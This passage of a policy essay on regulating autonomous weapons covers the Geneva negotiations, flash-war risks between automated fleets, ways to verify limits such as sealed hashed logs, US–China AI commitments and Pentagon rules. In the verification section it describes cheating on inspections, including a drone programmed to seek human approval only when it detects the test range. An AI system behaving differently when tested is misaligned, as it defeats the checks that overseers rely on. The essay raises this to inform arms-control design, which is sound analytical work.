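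Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version also drops the reference to ethical considerations and covers only IHL, whereas the draft covered all international law. The narrower scope matters most outside war. Police who used an autonomous weapon against a crowd would have to comply with human rights law, which restricts lethal force much more than IHL does, but the Geneva text would add nothing to that duty.

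Türkiye also put on record that the rule about mission settings does not prohibit autonomous functions, including those for self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised in advance. This reading is reasonable for a drone that dodges a missile, but it could also cover a swarm whose commander has authorised it to fire back at any launcher that fires on it, which is how a flash war might begin.

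### Reviews and tests

In a weapons legal review, a state checks its own weapon before adopting it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's members to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The state chooses the reviewers and does not have to publish their findings. Reviewers can assess an ordinary shell by studying its blast and fragments, but for an autonomous weapon they also have to study the targeting software and the places where the army plans to use it.

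Under the December draft, states would review a LAWS at every stage from study to adoption. By September, the text said states "must" conduct reviews, but only in accordance with their own obligations. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, said it would conduct reviews only as far as its own obligations require. The rule therefore adds little for states that already have a duty to review and may add nothing for those that do not.

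Another draft rule would require states to review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. Manufacturers may update the software every few weeks, and a new version might recognise camouflaged launchers better but confuse them with ambulances more often. A review of the old version would then give the commander false confidence. On 3 September the United States said it could not accept the rule, while Brazil called it absolutely central and suggested a compromise based on earlier American wording. Britain pointed out that reviewers should assess whether the modified weapon, rather than the modification itself, can comply with the law. Human Rights Watch does not list this rule among the deletions, so some version probably survived.

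States are also supposed to test LAWS in realistic simulations and train the people who use them. The draft does not specify how many missions testers should fly or whether they should report the worst one. An army could fly 20 missions in good weather, record no errors and claim to have complied. Even so, a duty to test gives an investigator a reason to ask for the results.

### How traceability disappeared

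The hardest argument about testing concerned the requirement that a LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC had urged delegates to keep the requirement, and the Nottingham representative proposed definitions for all four terms. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them.

The chair's draft of 3 September already no longer included explainability. The United States then said it would prefer to delete the whole sub-paragraph. Israel agreed, objecting especially that it was unclear what standard "traceable" set or how it related to IHL. Türkiye objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system, or in a human operator. Pakistan replied that it did not want absolute predictability either and would accept a qualifier, but could not see how states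 would ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how an army could estimate civilian harm if it could not predict what its weapon would do. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removes all four words.

Türkiye's objection to absolute predictability was fair, and the word "reasonably" would have met it. The objection does not apply to traceability, because an army can record what a weapon's sensors detected and what the weapon did even if nobody could have predicted it. That record is most valuable when the weapon acts unexpectedly. Israel's complaint about unclear standards was a reason to define the term, as the Nottingham representative had done. The deletion is probably the most damaging change of the final week for anyone who wants to close the accountability gap.

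### Accountability without an investigation

Delegates agreed easily that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but they had more trouble with what follows from that. The United States wanted time to consider the word "accountable", because some delegations use it as a synonym for "responsible" and others mean that someone who breaks the rules has to face consequences. These two meanings roughly match the difference between a responsibility gap and an accountability gap.

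The December draft obliges states to ensure individual accountability in line with their existing duties, and to prevent and suppress violations. Commanders and operators should get clear instructions, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and displays they can understand. These measures would leave useful evidence of what a commander knew before a launch.

The December text also required states to have effective internal mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that might involve violations. To avoid interfering in states' internal matters, In den Bosch cut this back. Britain noticed that the sentence no longer gave the mechanisms a purpose and suggested "addressing" incidents. The United States did not regard the duty as existing law and wanted to replace "must" with "need to", while Russia preferred "are encouraged to". Panama wanted to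 keep "must" so that someone would have to answer for violations.

Even under the stronger December version of the duty, an army would investigate itself, as the American military did after Kunduz and Minab. No outside body would receive the report, and victims' families would have no right to see it.

### Six failures, one text

The table compares the text with the failures that courts, investigators and researchers have found or can foresee. The text does not fully cover any of them.

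| Failure | Result | What the text contributes | What states would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve machine-made targets without really deciding | Absent | Nothing, because these systems fall outside the definition | Time, independent evidence and freedom to refuse |
| No one has the intent that a war crime requires | Partly covered | A rule against launches with effects nobody can anticipate and limit | A duty to make reckless breaches a crime |
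| A swarm repeats an error many times | Partly covered | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Tests for shared faults, with the worst mission reported |
| Logs are missing or secret | Absent | Nothing, since delegates removed traceability | Duties to record, keep and disclose logs |
| Victims get no payment or explanation | Absent | At most, mechanisms inside the state responsible | Compensation without proof of fault, and a right to an explanation |
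| Opposing systems set each other off | Absent | Limits that go only as far as IHL requires | Limits on automatic replies against crewed targets |

A person approved the attack on the school in Minab, so Maven was not a LAWS under the draft's definition, and Centcom could have complied with every paragraph and still destroyed the school. The draft's request that states reduce automation bias covers only LAWS, although that bias is most dangerous where a person approves a long list of proposals. Delegates could extend the request to decision-support systems without changing the definition.

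The text would only partly close the gap on criminal intent. McDougall found that states usually want to prohibit a weapon before they make its use a crime, and a binding version of the rule on unanticipated effects could serve as that prohibition. A prosecutor would still need a law that punishes the commander for breaking it. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines provides a precedent because it obliges members to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. Copying that clause would revive the argument about whether "wilfully" includes recklessness, so the drafters would have to settle the point in the new protocol.

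The text is weakest on flash wars, partly by design. The United States wanted to tie the measures on testing and bias more closely to compliance with IHL, and Pakistan and Ireland were willing to discuss it. Switzerland replied that states should be able to go beyond IHL where a measure is useful for other purposes. This matters for flash wars because two fleets can destroy each other's radars without breaking IHL. A limit on the number of attacks would slow such an exchange, but a commander who sets the limit only to protect civilians could make it very high in an empty strait, where automated forces are most likely to meet.

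The preamble of a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution already mentions the danger that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflicts and escalate them. On 3 September, Russia proposed adding a list of risks from the GGE's 2019 report, which includes unintended attacks, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. That list also omits escalation between states.

### The vote and the Review Conference

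In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favour. The ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The year before, 156 states backed a resolution asking CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

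Those votes are not binding, and they can make a treaty look closer than it is. By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 members had said they wanted to move to negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any single member can block the move.

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays Associated Press reporting. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop", according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.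 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the word "elaborate". Either way, the experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

Nakamitsu and the conference's Swiss president both called this a significant achievement. In their view, after more than ten years of discussion, the CCW has agreed for the first time to write an instrument, and nothing prevents it from being binding. Nakamitsu acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules.

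Campaigners see the result as another delay. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues the experts had left open. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the conference, Coyle had accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress.

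The supporters are right that the task has changed, because the 2023 mandate called only for elements of an instrument and the new one calls for the instrument itself. But the critics' forecast is more convincing, because the decision rule is the same. In September a few states used it to remove traceability and weaken other provisions in a single week. They can do the same to every article, and they can withhold agreement on whether the result should be legally binding. An early test will be whether they accept treaty verbs such as "shall" in the new drafts.

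### A protocol, a separate treaty or voluntary rules

A new CCW protocol, modeled on the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers, would have the best chance of including the states that build most of these weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all CCW members, and Russia says that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. But members adopt a protocol by consensus and then decide separately whether to join it. A government can therefore insist on weaker wording in exchange for its agreement and then decline to join, which leaves everyone else with the weak version.

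CCW members could get around part of this problem with Article 8, under which a majority can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 supporters among the members in August, one more than the 65 needed, and the September count was 70. But some of these supporters may be unwilling to break with consensus by formally requesting a conference. States that want delay could also demand that the conference itself decide by consensus.

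States could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without the opponents' consent. Canada hosted the signing of the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, after many states found the CCW's revised mines protocol too weak. According to Stern, a Stop Killer Robots representative called the CCW a dead end after the 2021 Review Conference and suggested the same course. The General Assembly can also start negotiations by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Willing states could add what the Geneva experts left out, including both ICRC proposals, traceability, police use and compensation.

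Most major military powers would stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. States outside a treaty may still change their behaviour if the weapon becomes stigmatised, and its makers may lose customers. But stigma did not keep Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states in the Mine Ban Treaty, which they decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. Security fears would also test a ban on autonomous weapons, probably sooner, since armies in Ukraine already rely on software when jamming cuts their links.

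Voluntary rules are the easiest to agree on. The United States said in 2021 that it preferred a non-binding text, and Türkiye wants the elements to remain a description of what states agree on. Because such rules create no legal liability, states might let them cover more, including decision-support systems and logs. Defence ministries can also apply them through purchase contracts, for example by requiring a drone's manufacturer to keep every software version and record the drone's sensor data. The UN's disarmament research institute has been preparing a field manual with realistic scenarios, which could help military lawyers ask the right questions before a launch.

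Voluntary rules are weak because a government can drop them when they become inconvenient, and the families of people killed cannot rely on them in court. The eleven principles of 2019 already included human responsibility, yet seven years later delegates could not agree on a firm duty to investigate. Voluntary rules would do the most good in armies that already want to behave well.

The best route also depends on which danger matters most. A treaty among willing states could narrow the accountability gap even if Russia and the United States stayed out, because each member would have to keep logs, investigate its own forces and compensate the people those forces harm. It would do much less to prevent a flash war, because if only one of two rival navies limits its automatic responses, the other can still start shooting by mistake and keep firing.

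## Whether rival states could keep and check limits

Suppose the two navies in the strait agree that their patrol drones will fire at a crewed ship only after a person approves the shot. Each navy can photograph the other's drones, count them in harbour and estimate the size of their warheads, but it cannot tell whether its rival is keeping the agreement, because the approval step exists only in software.

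### One drone, two settings

Arms control has worked best for objects that inspectors can count. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Replacing them would have taken years, so each side could expect some warning if the other rearmed.

A drone that waits for human approval to strike and one that doesn't can have the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead. An army could turn off the approval requirement on a thousand drones the night before a war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In that case, inspectors may need to examine a server hundreds of kilometres from any drone.

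A drone's hardware gives some evidence of whether a human approves its attacks. An attack drone with no receiver, as the Russian V2U appears to be, cannot receive approval after launch, while one with a receiver may or may not wait for it. States could therefore check a ban on attack drones without receivers fairly easily. They could also check limits on how many drones a ship carries or how close it comes to a rival's coast. These limits would not guarantee human approval, but they would reduce the damage a software fault could do.

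### What inspectors could check

If a navy secretly installed forbidden software on 50 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors who examined 60 drones chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. But the result would be valid only for the day of the inspection, and only if the inspectors could recognise the software. The table compares five possible checks.

| Check | What it could show | What a rival would learn | How a state could cheat |
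|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on a shared range | Whether the drone waits for approval in the situations tried | What its sensors recognise and how fast it reacts | Change the software afterwards |
| Observers at exercises | How many drones each crew directs, and what the drones do when jammed | Tactics, crew sizes and radio frequencies | Stage a carefully supervised exercise |
| Comparison of software versions | Whether a drone carries the version the army declared | Little, unless inspectors read the code | Hide a second mode in the declared version |
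| Sealed logs | Whether the log of an attack has changed since the army sealed it | Almost nothing until someone opens the log | Record a false approval, or claim that the log is lost |
| Inspection after an incident | What the wreckage and the recovered code contain | Nearly as much as from a captured weapon | Delay access and remove parts |

A state could also cheat on range tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and made the engines run more cleanly. Similarly, a drone could be programmed to ask for approval only when its position matched the test range's coordinates.

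Sealed logs are more promising because they keep most secrets until there is an incident to investigate. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The control station records what the sensors detected, what the operator ordered and when. Software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the record. The army keeps the record and gives only the hash to a neutral body. If a drone later sinks a ship, investigators can recalculate the record's hash. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the army handed over the original hash.

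A matching hash does not prove that the original record was true. An army could log an approval that no officer gave, or let one officer approve fifty attacks with a single click. Investigators could then have the same problem as with the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described, where somebody agreed to each attack but may not really have decided on it.

A government whose drone fired by mistake would have a strong reason to open its logs, since that might prevent a war. But its rival could learn from the logs what the drone's sensors can detect and what confuses them, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of guilt. If both sides trusted them, inspectors from a neutral country could examine the logs in private and report only whether a person had approved the shot.

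These checks would help more with disputes about a past incident than with warning of a future attack, because an army that planned to remove its limits could pass every inspection until it did so.

### Agreements against accidents

Rules about behaviour are easier to check because the other side can often see a violation as it happens. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some ships collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments promised that their ships would keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and not aim weapons at each other in mock attacks. The agreement also required notice of dangerous exercises, but it did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from both sides met regularly to discuss complaints, even during some of the worst years of the Cold War.

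In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. It would give states a forum for sharing information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy, and could build on existing US–China talks about incidents at sea.

Such an agreement could also set rules for drones, though these would have to be more exact than the rules for ships' captains. States could agree on a minimum distance, a radio signal for "lost link, returning home" and an office to call when a drone disappears. This would help with incidents that are hard to interpret, such as a missing drone that may have crashed or been shot down. If only one side followed the rules, its drones would keep giving way, and the other side could misuse the signal to bring an attack drone closer. The first side would probably stop trusting the signal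 after an incident or two, but it might have lost a ship by then.

States could also announce where their automatic weapons are switched on and what will trigger them, much as they warn ships and aircraft away from missile tests. This would reduce the risk of accidental encounters at close range. If two swarms fly towards each other at 30 metres per second each, a 12-kilometre buffer gives people 200 seconds to act. If only one side announces its zones, its rival learns which areas to avoid or exploit and gives nothing in return. The rival can also fly into the buffer, forcing the other side to choose between firing and backing away.

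To interrupt the chain of automatic replies, a default pause would make a weapon stop after a set number of shots until a person renewed its permission to fire. In the worst case of the earlier toy model, a pause after five exchanges would limit the response to about 2.5 times the first attack, instead of 237 times. Like an officer's refusal to fire back, a pause by one side works only if the other side's weapons are merely reacting.

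An order to recall the weapons could also stop the exchange, but a jammer might block it. A timer inside each weapon needs no radio link to stop the weapon when its permission runs out, but a signal has to renew that permission to keep the weapon active. The enemy could disarm the weapons by jamming this signal, so an army has to decide which failure it would rather risk.

Another possible limit is a ban on automatic links between warning sensors and weapons that can strike the other side. It would address false alarms like the one Petrov caught and exempt automatic defences that hit only incoming missiles. The Soviet Perimeter system shows how far a government might go without such a limit. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Specialists disagree about how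 it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

A state that keeps people between its sensors and its missiles gains some protection from its own false alarms even if its rival does not do the same, but it is still exposed to its rival's. Inspectors could hardly check whether a state was keeping this limit, because no nuclear power would let them examine its command system. Horowitz argues that a government's choice will depend on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident government can wait for a person to check a warning, while one that expects to lose its missiles in the first strike has more reason to automate and to hide that it has done so.

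Hotlines could help leaders with false alarms and with attacks by third parties, because each government could tell the other that it had not ordered an attack. They are too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but they could keep it from becoming a war. A hotline works only if both sides use it. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the kind of incident the hotline was meant for, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore the hotline, but they used it little afterwards.

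### What governments have promised so far

The broadest existing commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed it. They say they will review whether new systems are lawful, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and sets up no inspections, and China and Russia have not endorsed it. An early version also asked states to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before opening the text to other countries.

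In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than existing American policy. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which includes the warnings a president relies on. A government could comply with the Biden–Xi statement and still let software alone decide whether to report incoming missiles.

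In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking what counts as an incident and who will be on each end of the line. Different people would need to handle the theft of an AI model and the sinking of a destroyer by a munition. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He said it would carry warnings about serious incidents involving AI, so it might not cover a clash between drones.

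A separate military working group on crisis communication may matter more for the risk of flash wars. American and Chinese defence officials held its first meeting on 2 and 3 November, UA.News reports. The two governments had agreed to speed up work on a memorandum on the subject. The Pentagon did not describe any specific agreement from the meeting.

The most ambitious claim came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes three versions of the promise that Bessent gave CNBC. The strongest is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The other two are that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

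For the navies in the strait, the first version might prohibit automatic fire at a ship. The third would allow it once an admiral had ordered the patrol, and a patrol might not count as a major operation anyway. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm a rule about military operations.

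At the start of December, the two countries had agreed on a plan for an AI channel, and a military working group had met once. One American official had also described a spoken promise. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

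### Rules a government sets for itself

The United States has had its own rules since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. The directive sets conditions on these weapons rather than banning them. When the Pentagon updated it, Horowitz, then an official there, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

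The directive still sets substantial conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that, for the weapons it covers, three senior officials must approve a design before formal development and three must approve the weapon before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise in war, so the safeguard is weakest when soldiers are most likely to use the weapon.

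The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credited the 2023 version with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist tampering. An annual review could fix outdated definitions, but it also gives officials a regular opportunity to drop requirements that slow them down.

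Rules can also weaken without anyone repealing them. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It surveyed one official from each, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The principles are in a memo, which has less force than a directive, and the office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten positions by February. Most of the projects had at least begun to apply the principles, and ten projects are too few to judge the rest.

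The pressure to field these weapons is growing. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could develop expertise in testing, but its budget and reputation will depend on fielding more autonomous weapons.

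### Limits that suppliers set

A company can refuse to let an army use its software for certain purposes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) mentions a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether the department could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

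Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, not that such weapons are always wrong, and it offered to help with research on reliability. Its limit could therefore disappear as the models improve. The limit also allowed extensive military use. American forces reportedly used Claude within Maven to help choose targets in Iran, where people approved the strikes. The limit did not apply to the smaller, specialised programs that steer most drones.

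The June memorandum made it harder for other suppliers to do the same. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum also bars vendors from disabling systems that troops depend on. The government has a good argument for this ban, because a company should not be able to switch off a ship's defences during a battle. But the government can ban remote shutdown without punishing companies for negotiating limits before they sign a contract, since a supplier can set those limits without being able to shut anything down.

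A rival state can't rely on a supplier's refusal, because it can't see the contract and the army may buy from another supplier. The table compares how easily governments and companies could abandon the main commitments, with a possible CCW protocol for contrast.

| Commitment | Who can end it | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Any endorsing government, for itself | None |
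| Biden–Xi statement | Either government | None |
| AI incident channel | Either government, by not answering | None announced |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, which can also waive its senior review | Congress must hear of changes within 30 days |
| A supplier's limits | The company, or a government that buys elsewhere | Whatever the contract requires |
| A new CCW protocol | Any member, for itself | One year, or until the end of a war it is fighting when the year runs out |

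One of the better reasons to want a treaty is that a government losing a war cannot lawfully leave a CCW protocol until the war is over, whereas it can rewrite a directive overnight. It can still break the protocol, as governments have broken many others.

### Does restraint hand victory to the other side?

When Robert Work asked about enemies who "go to Terminators," he assumed that the side with fewer limits wins. The history of arms limits partly supports this fear, but less than those who hold it suggest.

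The most worrying precedent is submarine warfare. In 1936 the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first putting the crews in a safe place, and Germany joined the agreement soon afterwards. To comply, a submarine had to surface, which exposed it to guns and aircraft, and it had no room for survivors. Germany broke the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed because obeying it took away most of the weapon's advantage. A rule requiring every attack drone to keep a radio link could fail for the same reason wherever jamming is heavy.

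The European powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other's armies, partly because each feared retaliation. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not respond in kind. Fear of retaliation could keep two major powers within a limit on autonomous weapons, but it would do little to protect a country without such weapons.

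Cheating has not always brought an advantage either. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built up a huge programme. The United States had given up its own programme and did not restart it during the about twenty years that the Soviet Union broke the treaty, yet it did not lose the Cold War. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it did not need to match every Soviet weapon, though no war tested this. The INF Treaty, which did have inspections, lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

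Limits are therefore hardest on a state when they remove a capability that decides battles. The software that guides Ukrainian drones through jamming for the last few hundred metres may be such a capability, and few armies at war would give it up. The limits that would do most to prevent a flash war require less sacrifice, because they matter most before a war begins. If two navies required approval for shots at crewed ships in peacetime, they would give up speed they hope never to need, and they could keep automatic defences against incoming missiles. They would still be at greater risk from a surprise attack, but they could reduce that risk by keeping their fleets further apart.

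The belief that everyone is already racing can also exaggerate what states would give up by holding back. In a Carnegie Council podcast in about 2024, Scharre said that the world was not in an AI arms race, since the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 per cent of American military spending. That figure is now old, and the new command suggests that it has risen. He also said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, which is still true in Geneva.

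### Groups outside any treaty

The basic rules of IHL bind armed groups, but these groups cannot join a treaty between states. More than 50 have still signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines through Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, often because they wanted recognition or because the mines were killing their own supporters. A group that wants to terrorise civilians has neither of these reasons to accept limits.

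States can make it harder for such groups to get military explosives, long-range drones and jam-resistant navigation equipment, and they can refuse to arm groups that fight on their behalf. They can do much less to control software, because a group that obtains one copy of a recognition program can put it on every drone it has, and the cameras and processors are ordinary commercial products. States therefore have reason to keep effective defences against drones, including automatic defences. They don't have to give up limits on attacks against each other to do this, because they can shoot down a militia's drones without a swarm that fires back at another state's ships.

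Armed groups could cause a crisis even between states that keep their limits. In January 2018, Russia reported that 13 home-made drones had attacked its air and naval bases in Syria. Its defence ministry pointed to the "strange coincidence" that an American patrol aircraft had been flying nearby, and the Pentagon denied any involvement. The two governments had time to argue because no Russian weapon was set to fire automatically on the aircraft. If one had been, an armed group with home-made drones could have started a fight between two nuclear powers.
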